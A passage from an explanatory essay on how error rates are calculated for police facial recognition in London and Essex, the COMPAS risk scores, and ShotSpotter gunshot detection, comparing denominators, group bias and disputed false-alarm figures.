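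Ordinary deployments cannot show how many more targets the system missed at the higher threshold. In early 2024 it made one correct alert for about every 720 faces, as calculated from the two rates in the judgment. In the year to September 2025 it made one for about every 1,520. The system would produce this drop if it had begun to miss half its targets, but a move to busier places with a smaller share of wanted people would have the same effect and seems likelier. In the laboratory's test of the Corsight software, raising the threshold enough to cut false alerts more than twentyfold lost only about seven targets in 100.

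### One false alert near London Bridge

The High Court case began with one false match. Shaun Thompson volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people out of gang violence. On 23 February 2024 he walked past the cameras near London Bridge station, and the software matched him to a photograph of his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was accused of breaching bail after allegedly causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

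Officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the list but questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. He showed them a copy of his passport photograph on his phone, and they let him go after looking up his brother on the national police computer. The force later agreed to pay him a settlement.

This stop counts as one false alert in the statistics, the same as an alert that an officer dismissed at a glance. A laboratory test on unrelated volunteers would probably miss this kind of error. Brothers look alike, and relatives of someone who frequents an area are more likely than strangers to walk through it. If a watchlist includes local people, their relatives will therefore tend to pass the cameras too. The human check should have corrected the error, but it only partly worked, because the officers doubted the match and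 stopped him anyway.

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, later challenged the September 2024 policy, arguing that it gave the police too much freedom to choose where to use the cameras. They did not dispute the accuracy figures, and the judges stressed that it was not their role to decide the merits of the technology. The force's own account, *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*, correctly describes the outcome as a victory for the police, but the judgment gives both error rates and does not rule that either is the right one to quote.

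The evidence included an analysis by a statistician at the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the public body that enforces equality law. It covered 130 deployments between September 2024 and May 2025, in which police scanned about 1.7 million people against lists averaging 15,537 names. On average, they positively identified 0.06% of the people on the list, or roughly nine per deployment. The other 15,500 or so names led to no identifications, but each added a chance of a false match for every passer-by. The force's lists have grown from almost 7,300 people at Oxford Circus in February 2020 to about 18,500 by October 2026.

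### A year with ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's annual report covers the year to September 2025, when ten of 2,077 alerts were false, a per-alert rate of 0.48%. The force's press release gave only the per-scan rate, which is odd because the per-alert rate was also very good. The public had heard for six years that most alerts were wrong, and the force could now have answered its critics using their own measure. According to the force, officers stopped six of the ten people and spoke to each for less than five minutes, and none was arrested. Eight of the ten were Black, the BBC reported in *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025).

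These numbers depend on who decides that an alert was false, and the way the force records this seems to have reversed since the trials. The Metropolitan Police table for 2026 sorts alerts into four columns: confirmed true, unconfirmed true, confirmed false and unconfirmed false. Its rows to 16 October add up to roughly 4.65 million faces and 2,880 alerts, including 17 confirmed false alerts, about 50 unconfirmed true alerts and no unconfirmed false alerts.

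Unconfirmed alerts counted as mistakes in 2018 and 2019, but they count as successes in 2026. Each entry may be justified. An officer who sees two nearly identical photographs and then loses the person in a crowd has reason to think the software was right. But it would be surprising if all 50 alerts were right.

The 17 confirmed mistakes make up 0.6% of alerts in 2026. If all 50 unconfirmed alerts were also mistakes, the figure would be 2.3%, and the per-scan rate would be about 0.0014%. If the critics are right about unverified matches, the published error rates could be up to four times as high, but the system would still be far better than the one Fussey and Murray observed.

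The table also has some clear errors. For 1 October in Uxbridge, it gives one false alert among 12,308 faces and a false alert rate of 0.00008%. The correct rate is 0.008%, a hundred times higher; someone apparently wrote the fraction and added a percent sign. Two days earlier, in Bromley, the force recorded seven alerts and four arrests but entered zero in all four columns for whether the alerts were right. Such errors barely change the yearly totals but could badly mislead someone looking up a single day. Rates this small are also hard to check by eye.

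### The same rate per face in three police forces

The British Transport Police's 2026 trial scanned over 330,000 faces at London stations, and its only alert was false. This makes it a real example of what Big Brother Watch illustrated with an invented crowd. Essex Police had scanned a similar number of faces over 38 deployments by early 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Essex Police reveal impressive accuracy of LFR from Corsight, Digital Barriers* (2025).

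| Force | Faces scanned | Alerts | False alerts | Per-scan error rate | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metropolitan Police, year to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 2,077 | 10 | 0.0003% | 0.48% |
| Essex Police, October 2023 to early 2025 | 383,356 | 61 | 1 | 0.0003% | 1.6% |
| British Transport Police, 2026 | About 330,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.0003% | 100% |

The 100% in the bottom row comes from one alert. Even if only one alert in five at these stations were wrong in the long run, one short trial in five would begin with a false alert, and a trial that ended there would have an error rate of 100%. A single correct alert would have lowered the rate to 50%. The per-scan rate is almost as uncertain. One false alert in 330,000 faces is consistent with a true rate as high as one in 60,000 or as low as one in 13 million, so the agreement between the three forces in the table is partly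 luck.

The trial's more informative result is that the cameras found nobody on the transport police's list. At the Metropolitan Police's rate of one correct alert for every 1,520 faces, they would have found more than 200 people, and at Essex's lower rate about 50. Chance cannot explain a gap that large. Either very few people on the list used those stations during the trial, or the system failed to recognise them. The first seems more likely, given how well the technology has done elsewhere, and it would mean that the police had picked the wrong list or the wrong place. Big Brother Watch called the figures "laughable", which is a reasonable comment on the trial's usefulness but not on how often the software confuses strangers, because one mistake in 330,000 faces is about what the Metropolitan Police's record would predict.

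Small trials can also make a system look better than it is. The Home Office tested live facial recognition at the port of Holyhead, in Wales, in November 2025. In the first three sessions listed in *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), the system scanned 3,571 faces and raised one alert, which was correct. The table gives an incorrect alert rate of 0 for each session. But a system with the error rate of Oxford Circus in 2020, about one false alarm in 1,200 faces, would produce no false alarms in a crowd of that size about one time in 20. The Holyhead result is encouraging, but the sample is far too small to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one.

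### Alerts without an arrest

Once only one alert in 200 was wrong, the per-alert error rate was no longer much use to critics in London, so they looked at how often alerts led to arrests. The 2,077 alerts in the year to September 2025 led to 962 arrests, or 46%. In its response to the annual report, Big Brother Watch (2025) said that most of the people the cameras flagged were not wanted for arrest. Garbett made a similar comparison for the calendar year, in which police made 1,130 arrests and stopped 925 people without taking further action.

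The 1,115 alerts that led to no arrest made up 54% of all alerts, but that figure is not an error rate, because only ten of them were false by the force's count. In the other 1,105, the software had found a person who was on the list, and the officers had no reason to arrest them or chose not to.

Some correct alerts end without an arrest by design. Many people on the watchlist are living under conditions set by a court rather than evading arrest, and officers stop them to check whether they are complying. One man convicted of stalking and harassment was banned from using software that hid his browsing history. After the cameras identified him in Lewisham in July 2025, officers found such an app on his phone, and he was sent to prison. Had he obeyed the order, the same correct alert would have led to a short conversation and been recorded as an alert without an arrest. Officers have found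 a breach in 21% of these checks, according to ADS Group's *Met makes arrest milestone using LFR*.

The force made 85 arrests for breaches of conditions during the year. If 21% of checks found a breach, there were roughly 400 checks, and about 320 of them ended without an arrest for a breach. Those would account for fewer than a third of the 1,105. The 21% may come from a slightly different period, but even a generous allowance for that leaves several hundred correct alerts that compliance checks do not explain.

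Some of these people were probably never stopped, and one person may have set off several alerts. Others may have been on the list because of old information. Fussey and Murray saw this in the trials, when the cameras flagged people for serious offences that the courts had already dealt with. Officers sometimes arrested them for a more minor offence, which would probably not have put them on the list. Such an alert is correct by every measure of the software even though the list is out of date. Neither the per-scan rate nor the per-alert rate counts it as an error, and the share of alerts without an arrest is the only published figure that reflects the problem, even indirectly.

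The share is a very rough indicator because it depends on whom the police choose to list. If they removed everyone under court conditions, it would fall without any change in the software. Results on individual days in 2026 also vary widely. On 26 March in Tooting, south London, the system raised 15 alerts, all recorded as true, which led to two arrests and 12 cases of no action. On 27 April in Uxbridge, 14 true alerts also led to only two arrests, but 11 of the others ended in some outcome other than arrest, a difference that arrest figures alone would not show.

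Arrest counts also do not show how many people were convicted or whether the cameras were worth using. The force says that more than 1,000 of its first 1,400 or so arrests through facial recognition led to a charge or caution. It has also begun to publish arrests per unit of time. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* (2026) reports 173 arrests in 24 operations during a six-month pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon. That rate implies about 100 hours of operation and leaves out the officers' time. Garbett asked how many officers the deployments used, but the force refused to give a figure, so nobody outside it can compare the cameras with the same officers doing other work.

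People who were stopped and then let go have even less information. Garbett asked the Mayor of London whether they could receive a written record, for instance to explain to an employer why they were late. The Mayor replied that police are not required to make a record when they stop and speak to someone, whether or not a camera prompted the stop.

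## Comparing groups when the denominators disagree

An overall error rate averages over everyone a system scans, so it can hide that the system errs far more often with some groups than with others. Comparing groups also requires choosing a denominator, and one choice can show a bias where another shows none. The best-known dispute of this kind began in American courts.

### The same scores, biased and unbiased

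COMPAS is a program that scores defendants from one to ten for their risk of reoffending, and some US judges consult it. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, collected the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. They counted a score of five or more as higher risk. Here are their counts, with the rates calculated from them.

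| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Scored | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Arrested again | 1,901 (51%) | 966 (39%) |
| Labelled higher risk | 2,174 | 854 |
| Labelled, but not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| False alarms ÷ people not arrested again | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False alarms ÷ people labelled | 37.0% | 40.9% |
| False alarms ÷ everyone scored | 21.8% | 14.2% |

ProPublica used the first of the three rates and concluded that the program wrongly labelled Black defendants nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied in a 2016 report by William Dieterich and colleagues that the second rate was the right one. By that measure the label was, if anything, slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Neither side used the third rate, which would have been about one and a half times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

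### Why the rates cannot all match

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) that no adjustment to the program could have satisfied both sides. With p for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate, as before,

f = p ÷ (1 − p) × (1 − precision) ÷ precision × r

This is the earlier formula for the per-alert error rate, solved for f. If two groups have the same precision and recall but different base rates, f has to differ between them.

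Suppose a program labels 1,000 people in each of two groups, with 60% precision and 60% recall in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correct labels | 300 | 180 |
| Wrong labels | 200 | 120 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

To raise the share of innocent members it labels in group B to 40%, the program would have to label 280 of them. Keeping precision at 60% would then take 420 correct labels, but the group has only 300 reoffenders. The program could instead lower group A's share to 17%, with 86 wrong labels, but at 60% precision it would find only 129 of the group's 500 reoffenders, and recall would fall to 26%.

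When base rates differ, a system can have the same error rates and the same precision in both groups only if it raises no false alarms, because precision is then 100% in both. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for risk scores, rather than yes-or-no labels, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*.

### Which rate fairness requires

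Since the rates cannot all be equal, the debate turned to which ones should be. Northpointe argues that "high risk" should mean the same thing to a judge whoever the defendant is. ProPublica argues that people who will not reoffend should not be twice as likely to be labeled high risk because of their race. Chouldechova added that if the label leads to harsher treatment, unequal false positive rates mean that people in one group who would not reoffend are, on average, treated more harshly than those in the other.

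In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Brian Hedden (2021) imagined people who each carry a coin with a known bias and sit in one of two rooms. A program that predicts heads with exactly the right probability for every coin is surely fair to everybody, yet its false positive rates can differ between the rooms because the rooms hold different mixtures of coins. Hedden concluded that, of the usual criteria, only the requirement that a score mean the same thing in every group could be necessary for fairness. A year earlier, in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Deborah Hellman (2020) had argued that equal precision concerns what to believe about people, while fairness is mostly about how to treat them, so the balance between the two kinds of mistake matters. In Broward County, there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, against 349 and 461 among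 White defendants.

Equalising the false positive rate requires a stricter threshold for one group than for the other. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness*, estimated that doing this with the Broward scores would have increased violent crime by about 7%.

All of this takes the base rates as given, but they are unreliable. ProPublica counted arrests, which depend partly on whom the police choose to arrest. Matias Barenstein (2019) also found, in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, that the journalists had kept over 40% too many reoffenders in their data, and that the true rate of rearrest was 36%, not 45%. The mistake hardly affected ProPublica's headline figure, which leaves reoffenders out of the calculation, but it inflated precision, the rate Northpointe preferred.

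Base rates can also vary by group in facial recognition. Imagine that a million people from each of two groups pass the cameras, and that the software wrongly flags one innocent person in 100,000 and recognises 90% of targets in both groups. If the police list one person in 1,000 from the first group and one in 2,000 from the second, the software will raise about ten false alarms in each group, but 900 correct alerts in the first and 450 in the second. The per-alert error rates are then 1.1% and 2.2%, so by this measure the software seems twice as unreliable for the group that the police list less often.

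### Eight of ten false alerts

The Metropolitan Police's cameras wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, eight of whom were Black. According to the BBC, the force said that the sample was very small and that any imbalances were "not statistically significant". Big Brother Watch called it disturbing that 80% of the innocent people flagged were Black. The 80% is a share of the false alerts and doesn't measure how likely a Black passer-by was to trigger one.

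Calculating the error rate per face scanned for Black people requires knowing how many of the 3.1 million faces belonged to them, and no such figure exists. To protect privacy, the system deletes the data of anyone who does not trigger an alert, including the data needed for this denominator. Someone could still estimate it by counting a sample of the crowd by eye. Without an estimate, the best one can do is calculate the rate for several assumed values.

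| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of eight or more in ten if the software treated everyone alike | Risk to a Black passer-by compared with others |
|---|---|---|
| 13.5% | 1 in 260,000 | 26 times |
| 25% | 1 in 2,400 | 12 times |
| 40% | 1 in 80 | 6 times |
| 50% | 1 in 18 | 4 times |

At the usual one-in-20 cut-off for statistical significance, the imbalance is consistent with chance only if nearly half of the faces were Black. In the 2021 census 13.5% of Londoners were Black, and no borough had a share above about 27%. Crowds on shopping streets differ from the resident population, but half seems high for a whole year's deployments. The force may have made a different comparison, such as with the ethnicity of everyone flagged, but it did not explain its comparison in the statement the BBC quoted.

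Ten cases make chance an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they are too few to measure its size. If a quarter of the faces were Black, the data would fit a risk for Black people anywhere from about two and a half to over a hundred times that of other people. The ten cases also cannot show how much of the gap comes from the software and how much from the watchlist. Software mostly confuses people of the same sex and ethnicity, so a list with many Black people on it gives each Black passer-by more chances to be mistaken for someone on it. Even at 12 times the risk of others, a Black passer-by's chance of a false alert would have been about one in 100,000.

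Garbett says that the force uses the cameras disproportionately against Black people and other ethnic minorities. If so, Black people make up a larger share of the faces scanned than of the census population, and the software is less biased per scan than a comparison with census shares suggests. Black people would also be falsely flagged more often, even if the software were equally accurate for every group.

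### What the laboratory tests can detect

A laboratory can count the passes by each group, so it has the missing denominator. In the 2023 test of the software the Metropolitan Police use, Mansfield compared the volunteers with 178,000 custody photographs, split equally between men and women and between Asian, Black and White people. The table shows how many volunteers set off at least one false alert. Black volunteers made 29% of the passes, Asian volunteers 26% and White volunteers 45%.

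| Threshold | Asian | Black | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.62 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 4 | 11 | 0 |
| 0.56 | 8 | 22 | 3 |

The excess among Black volunteers was statistically significant at a setting of 0.56, but the differences were not significant at 0.60 and above. Mansfield recommended using 0.60 or higher where possible. The table is consistent with both the police summary, *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, which reports that some settings show no significant difference between groups, and Big Brother Watch (2023), which said that the study confirmed "significant race and sex biases" that settings could mitigate.

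Fussey's objection to the force's claims of equal treatment rests on seven false matches. These are the seven people in the 0.60 row, who set off 12 false alerts between them. With numbers this small, only a very large difference could reach significance, so the lack of a significant result is weak evidence that the groups are treated alike. None of the seven was White, and the chance of that in a random draw of seven volunteers is about 2%. This comparison comes to mind only after seeing the data, so it is somewhat weaker evidence than the 2% suggests, but it points the same way as the rows below.

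The force now uses a setting of 0.64, at which the test found no false alerts for anybody. But the test was too small to reveal a bias at that setting. At the rate seen on London's streets, and allowing for the test's much longer watchlist, 4,000 passes would produce a false alert only about one time in seven. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues, academics who study the use of probabilistic tools in criminal justice, add that a difference in error rates can be unfair in practice without being statistically significant. They also note that police routinely delete watchlists after each operation, so nobody can later check how the force compiled them.

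In 2026 the National Physical Laboratory tested the Corsight software, which Essex Police use, with the same volunteers and videos. The rates here are false alerts per pass against the full list of 180,000.

| Threshold | False alerts | Asian | Black | White | Black rate ÷ overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 48 | 0.71% | 3.52% | 0.12% | 2.9 |
| 50 | 21 | 0.20% | 1.71% | 0% | 3.3 |
| 55 | 7 | 0.10% | 0.54% | 0% | 3.2 |
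| 60 | 2 | 0% | 0.18% | 0% | 3.6 |

The laboratory found a statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at thresholds of 50 and below, and none at 55 or 60. But Black volunteers had about three times the overall rate at every threshold, as the last column shows, while the number of alerts fell as the threshold rose. One Black woman caused five of the seven alerts at 55, so that row alone is weak evidence. The pattern across the rows is stronger evidence, although the rows are not independent, since anyone who triggers an alert at 55 also triggers one at 45.

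The laboratory calls a system "equitable", even if error rates differ significantly between groups, as long as the worst-affected group has fewer than one false alert per 1,000 passes, the College of Policing's limit. For Black women at a threshold of 50, the expected rate is one in 375 with a list of 18,000, which fails, and about one in 3,700 with a list of 1,800, which passes. Their risk relative to everyone else's is the same in both cases. The standard is defensible because tripling a tiny risk still leaves it tiny, but it will mislead readers who take "equitable" to mean "equal".

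### Two studies for Essex Police

Essex Police also commissioned a University of Cambridge study by Matt Bland and Jacob Verrey. In February 2025, 188 actors walked past police cameras during live deployments in Chelmsford. At the force's threshold of 55, the system recognised 50.7% of those on the watchlist, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. The National Physical Laboratory had found 89% at the same threshold. Part of the gap may come from the photographs, since the laboratory's watchlist used sharp portraits taken on the day of its test. An advisory committee told the force to bring the two teams together and ask why their results differed, according to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025).

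The Cambridge study found a bias in recall, which divides by the people on the watchlist. In *Equality impact assessment*, the force's own review, Jennings (2026) explains that if 100 Black and 100 White people on the list walked past, the system would correctly identify about ten more of the Black people. It also recognised men more often than women. By the usual standard, the software was more accurate for Black people, but being recognised here means being stopped by the police. Bland told Wilding and Booth, in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, that an offender passing the cameras was more likely to be identified if Black. In the laboratory's results, recall was also higher for Black men (94%) than for White men (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

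False alerts were rare in the Cambridge study, but four of the six people misidentified were Black, and Black people made up a quarter of the sample. That would happen by chance about one time in 27. Wilding and Booth report that the researchers thought it "unlikely to be due to chance alone". Jennings nevertheless reports that the study found no disparity in incorrect identification. Essex Police similarly tells the public in *Live Facial Recognition* that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. Six cases are too few to show whether there is a disparity, and the force could fairly have said so.

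The two studies also had opposite implications for the force's threshold. The Cambridge researchers suggested setting it below 55. In the laboratory's data, lowering it from 55 to 45 narrows the gap in recall between Black and White men from eight points to five. But it also raises the false positive rate for Black volunteers from 0.54% to 3.52%, while the rate for White volunteers reaches only 0.12%. Lowering the threshold therefore makes the system fairer to people on the list but less fair to everyone else. Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, advised against going below 50 and saw little gain in going to 51. The force paused its deployments in August 2025, asked the supplier to adjust the software, and resumed in April 2026 at 55. A company announcement in Biometric Update, *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*, reports 353,000 faces since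 then without a false match.

The unit of counting also caused trouble in Essex. The force chose its software partly on the basis of a 2022 American test that reported false match rates of 0.05% for White women and 0.11% for Black women, the lowest and highest of four groups. Jennings describes the difference as six in 10,000, the smallest of any software tested at the time, but the rate for Black women was still more than twice the rate for White women. The 10,000 also refers to comparisons between two photographs, and each face that passes the cameras in Essex goes through about 2,000 comparisons, one for each name on a typical list. At the setting used in the test, most innocent passers-by would set off an alert, so the figures are a poor guide to the stricter setting used on the street.

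The number of faces the force has scanned is also uncertain. Jennings and the Essex Police website both report four false alerts in 76 deployments, but Jennings counts 2,586,230 faces and the website gives "more than 108,000 faces". The larger number must be closer, because one deployment in October 2024 alone scanned 39,401 faces. Neither total is broken down by ethnicity, and the force does not routinely record the ethnicity of people on its watchlists.

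### Searches of stored photographs

Police also search for a face after the event by comparing a picture from a crime scene with stored custody photographs. In December 2025 the Home Office published a test of the software that does this for the Police National Database, which forces across the country share. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports 3,914 searches using photographs of the same volunteers, against about 180,000 custody images that did not include the person being searched for. At a threshold of 0.8, the software wrongly returned somebody in 0.04% of searches for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men.

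These differences are statistically significant, and the gap between Black and White people is more than a hundredfold. At a threshold of 0.9 the false matches disappeared, but the software found the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for White people and 87% for Black people. As with the Essex cameras, changing the threshold moved the disparity from one error rate to another. According to *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan ID v5.5*, the Home Office said the police were confident that existing training and practices protect the public from the bias. The Home Office still asked the police inspectorate for an inspection, which police chiefs supported.

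Dividing by the number of searches leaves out the people whom false matches harm. They are the people the software wrongly picks out of the database, not the unknown person in the crime-scene picture. Wilding and Booth mention a man whom police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, about 100 miles away, after a search confused him with another man of south Asian heritage.

The laboratory therefore also estimated who would be the best match in searches that should have found nobody, at a threshold of 0.7. If police searched equally for all six combinations of sex and ethnicity, 37% of the wrong best matches would be Black women and 4% White men. If searches were in proportion to actual arrests, White men would make up 29% and Black women 9%. White men would then have the most wrong matches. But they account for about 69% of those arrests and Black women for 1%, so a search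 for a Black woman would still be far more likely to return an innocent person.

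## Gunshot sensors and weapon scanners: who decides that an alert was wrong

An officer who doubts a face match can ask the person for identification, but a gunshot is over before the police arrive and may leave nothing to check. So people still disagree about the error rate of ShotSpotter, an American system that listens for gunfire, even though both sides use the number of alerts as the denominator. The company that sells it says fewer than 1% of alerts are false alarms, while critics say almost 90% lead police to no sign of a gun crime.

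### From a bang to an alert

SoundThinking, the company behind ShotSpotter, installs microphones across a neighbourhood. Software detects loud, sudden sounds and works out where each one came from, mainly by comparing when it reached different sensors. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so a sensor that picks up a bang half a second after another sensor does is about 170 metres farther from the source. Each pair of sensors narrows down the possible places, and several pairs together give a location.

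The software discards sounds that are clearly not gunfire. A SoundThinking employee listens to the rest, examines the sound wave, and either dismisses the sound or sends an alert to the police. According to the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight*, published in June 2024, alerts in June 2023 took 43 seconds on average to reach the police, and the first officers arrived just under four minutes later.

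A ShotSpotter alert has already passed one human check, unlike an alert from a police camera. Reviewers dismiss most of the sounds they check, so the error rate per sound would be much lower than the rate per alert, but neither side quotes the rate per sound.

### Errors that customers report

SoundThinking advertises 97% accuracy, based on an audit it commissioned, Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023). In 2022 the company sent its customers 270,367 alerts, and the audit put accuracy at 97.63%. The errors include shots the system missed and shots it placed more than 25 metres from their true location. False alarms made up only 0.36% of alerts, or roughly 970.

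An alert is counted among those 970 only if a police force reports it as a possible error and SoundThinking agrees after its own review. Every other alert counts as correct, including those where officers found nothing and did not report it. If police reported only one in every hundred false alarms, a published rate of 0.36% would mean that 36% of alerts were false. *Research Findings*, published by the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal group that opposes the system, says that Chicago's police never report an alert merely because they found nothing.

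Edgeworth tested for under-reporting by recalculating accuracy without the customers that reported the fewest errors, and separately by assuming that they had reported as often as a customer at the tenth percentile. Accuracy fell by less than 1% each time. The test shows that a few customers that rarely report errors do not distort the average, but it cannot detect under-reporting by most customers. Error rates based on users' appeals against removed posts have the same weakness.

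### Evidence that officers find

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) uses what officers recorded at the scene to assess 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021. Officers recorded an outcome for 41,830 alerts, of which 4,556 were probably gun crimes. The summary gives this as 9.1%, which is the share of all alerts, while the share of alerts with a recorded outcome is 10.9%.

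The second figure is probably better. The records include 8,379 alerts marked as duplicates and 8,346 with no outcome. These numbers are so close that most of the alerts with no outcome are probably duplicates.

The definition of a gun crime has a fairly small effect on the rate. About 1,050 of the 4,556 cases were for illegally carrying or possessing a gun or ammunition, which does not prove that anybody had fired. The Inspector General left out 766 cases of damage to vehicles or property, some of which may have been bullet holes. Removing the possession cases lowers the rate to 8.4%, and adding the damage cases to the original count raises it to 12.7%.

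The MacArthur Justice Center's *Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae* (2021) supported a defendant who wanted a court to examine ShotSpotter's reliability. The center's lawyers counted 46,743 alerts from July 2019 to April 2021. Police recorded no incident involving a gun after 41,470 of them (88.7%) and filed no case report after 40,012 (85.6%). The lawyers and the Inspector General used the same city dispatch records for periods that overlap by more than 15 months, so their agreement is not independent evidence. MacArthur's later count, for the year to April 2022, came to 90.4%.

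New York's records are more useful because they separate alerts that officers judged false from alerts they could not confirm or rule out. Of 940 alerts in June 2023, officers confirmed 122 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded (for example, because the sound was firecrackers), and left 771 unconfirmed. The confirmed share ranged from 8% to 20% across the eight months the Comptroller sampled.

| Source | Alerts in the denominator | Alerts in the numerator | Share |
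|---|---|---|---|
| Edgeworth Economics | 270,367, all customers, 2022 | About 970 that police reported and the company accepted as false | 0.36% |
| Chicago Office of Inspector General | 41,830 with an outcome, 2020–21 | 37,274 with no recorded gun crime | 89.1% |
| MacArthur Justice Center | 46,743, Chicago, 2019–21 | 41,470 with no recorded gun incident | 88.7% |
| New York City Comptroller | 940, June 2023 | 818 unfounded or unconfirmed | 87.0% |

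The 47 unfounded alerts alone are 5% of New York's total, about 14 times the national rate in the first row. One month of data from one city is not enough to establish the national rate, but it suggests that customers leave many false alarms unreported.

### Counting the unsettled alerts

Metropolitan Police officers in London also had to classify alerts they could not check, but those were a small minority by 2026. In New York they were 82% of the total, so the error rate depends almost entirely on how they are counted. It is 5% if all 771 were real gunfire and 87% if none were. Leaving them out gives 47 errors among 169 settled alerts, or 28%. That is probably too low, because a backfire is even harder to confirm than a shooting once the car has driven away.

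Brad Lander, then the New York City Comptroller, used the highest of these figures. In *Comptroller Lander Declines to Register ShotSpotter Contract Renewal* (2025), he said that false positives sent officers to car backfires and other loud noises nearly 87% of the time. His auditors had found that officers could identify such a cause, or otherwise rule out a shooting, in 5% of cases.

SoundThinking's reply to MacArthur, *Why the MacArthur Justice Center Report is Wrong*, defines a false positive as an alert when there was no gunfire, regardless of what officers find afterwards. (It gives the rate as 5%, apparently a mistake for the usual 0.5%.) In a letter to the Comptroller, SoundThinking (2024) listed reasons police might find no evidence of a real shooting. Revolvers do not eject their casings, people who shoot from cars may drive off with the casings inside, and others pick them up.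 Many shots hit nobody, and witnesses may refuse to talk.

These are good reasons to expect many real shootings among the unconfirmed alerts, but they do not show how many. If officers never confirm a shooting that did not happen, then

share of alerts that are real = share confirmed ÷ share of real shootings that officers can confirm

In New York the first number on the right was 13%. Nobody knows the second.

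| Share of real shootings that officers can confirm | Share of alerts that are real | Per-alert error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 93% | 7% |
| 20% | 65% | 35% |
| 30% | 43% | 57% |
| 50% | 26% | 74% |
| 100% | 13% | 87% |

The company's error rate is even roughly right in New York only if officers miss the evidence of about six in every seven real shootings, while the critics' figure is right only if officers never miss any.

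A second report that SoundThinking commissioned, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Analysis of the MacArthur Justice Center Study on ShotSpotter in Chicago*, applied MacArthur's method to emergency calls in Chicago that reported a person shot. In the districts with ShotSpotter, only 1,430 of 2,897 such calls (49%) ended with a gun-related code. Officers enter the code at the scene and nobody updates it, so it may not reflect a victim who had already left for hospital.

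If all those callers were right, officers recorded about half of the real shootings, and by the equation about 22% of Chicago's alerts are real. Some callers were surely mistaken, which would mean that officers confirm more than half of real shootings and that 22% is too high. But most alerts probably involve no victim, and a casing in the grass is harder to find than a wounded person, which would make 22% too low. I don't expect the second effect to be small.

 

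SoundThinking also argues that most gunfire never prompts an emergency call, so the lack of a call proves little. That is certainly true of some cases. *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology* (Hecke, 2026) describes a murder scene in August 2024 that officers reached only because of an alert. But the company relies on a figure, cited in both Edgeworth reports, that 88% of gunfire goes unreported. That figure comes from a study that used ShotSpotter's own data to count gunfire, and so treated its alerts as correct. False alarms prompt few calls, so if half the alerts in that study were false, the unreported share of real gunfire could be nearer 75%.

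### Tests with real gunfire

A live-fire test avoids both biases, because the testers know when they fired. In an early trial in Redwood City, California, the system detected 25 of 31 test shootings, a recall of 81%. The MacArthur brief points out that the trial never measured how often other noises set off an alert. It also quotes a letter in which a ShotSpotter vice president confirmed that Chicago had no live-fire test. *SoundThinking's Black Box Gunshot Detection Method* (2023), a law review article, argues that the company's accuracy claims have no legitimate scientific basis without validation tests.

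To measure false alarms, testers would also have to set off fireworks and run noisy machinery without telling the reviewers. This would show how often each noise triggers a false alert, but to predict the share of alerts that are false, they would also need to know how common each noise is. An easier check would be to have independent experts judge recordings from a random sample of unconfirmed alerts, mixed with known gunshots and known fireworks. SoundThinking did send the Comptroller recordings of unconfirmed alerts that it considers obvious gunfire, but it chose them itself, so they cannot show what share of all 771 unconfirmed alerts were gunfire.

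### What the contracts measured

New York required SoundThinking to score at least 90% on this formula:

alerts ÷ (alerts + shootings missed + shootings wrongly dismissed)

False alarms raise the score because they count as alerts. In Manhattan in February 2022 there were 105 alerts, 25 missed shootings and five wrongly dismissed ones, which gives a score of 78%. Another 165 false alarms would have raised it to 90%. SoundThinking's letter calls the target a "90% accuracy rate", but it is closer to recall. It is a generous version of recall, because a missed shooting counts only if police know about it, while an alert counts without confirmation.

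In February 2025 the Comptroller refused to register a renewal of the contract to December 2027, objecting mainly to an option for an extra year. The office can review only procedure, so the audit played no part in the decision.

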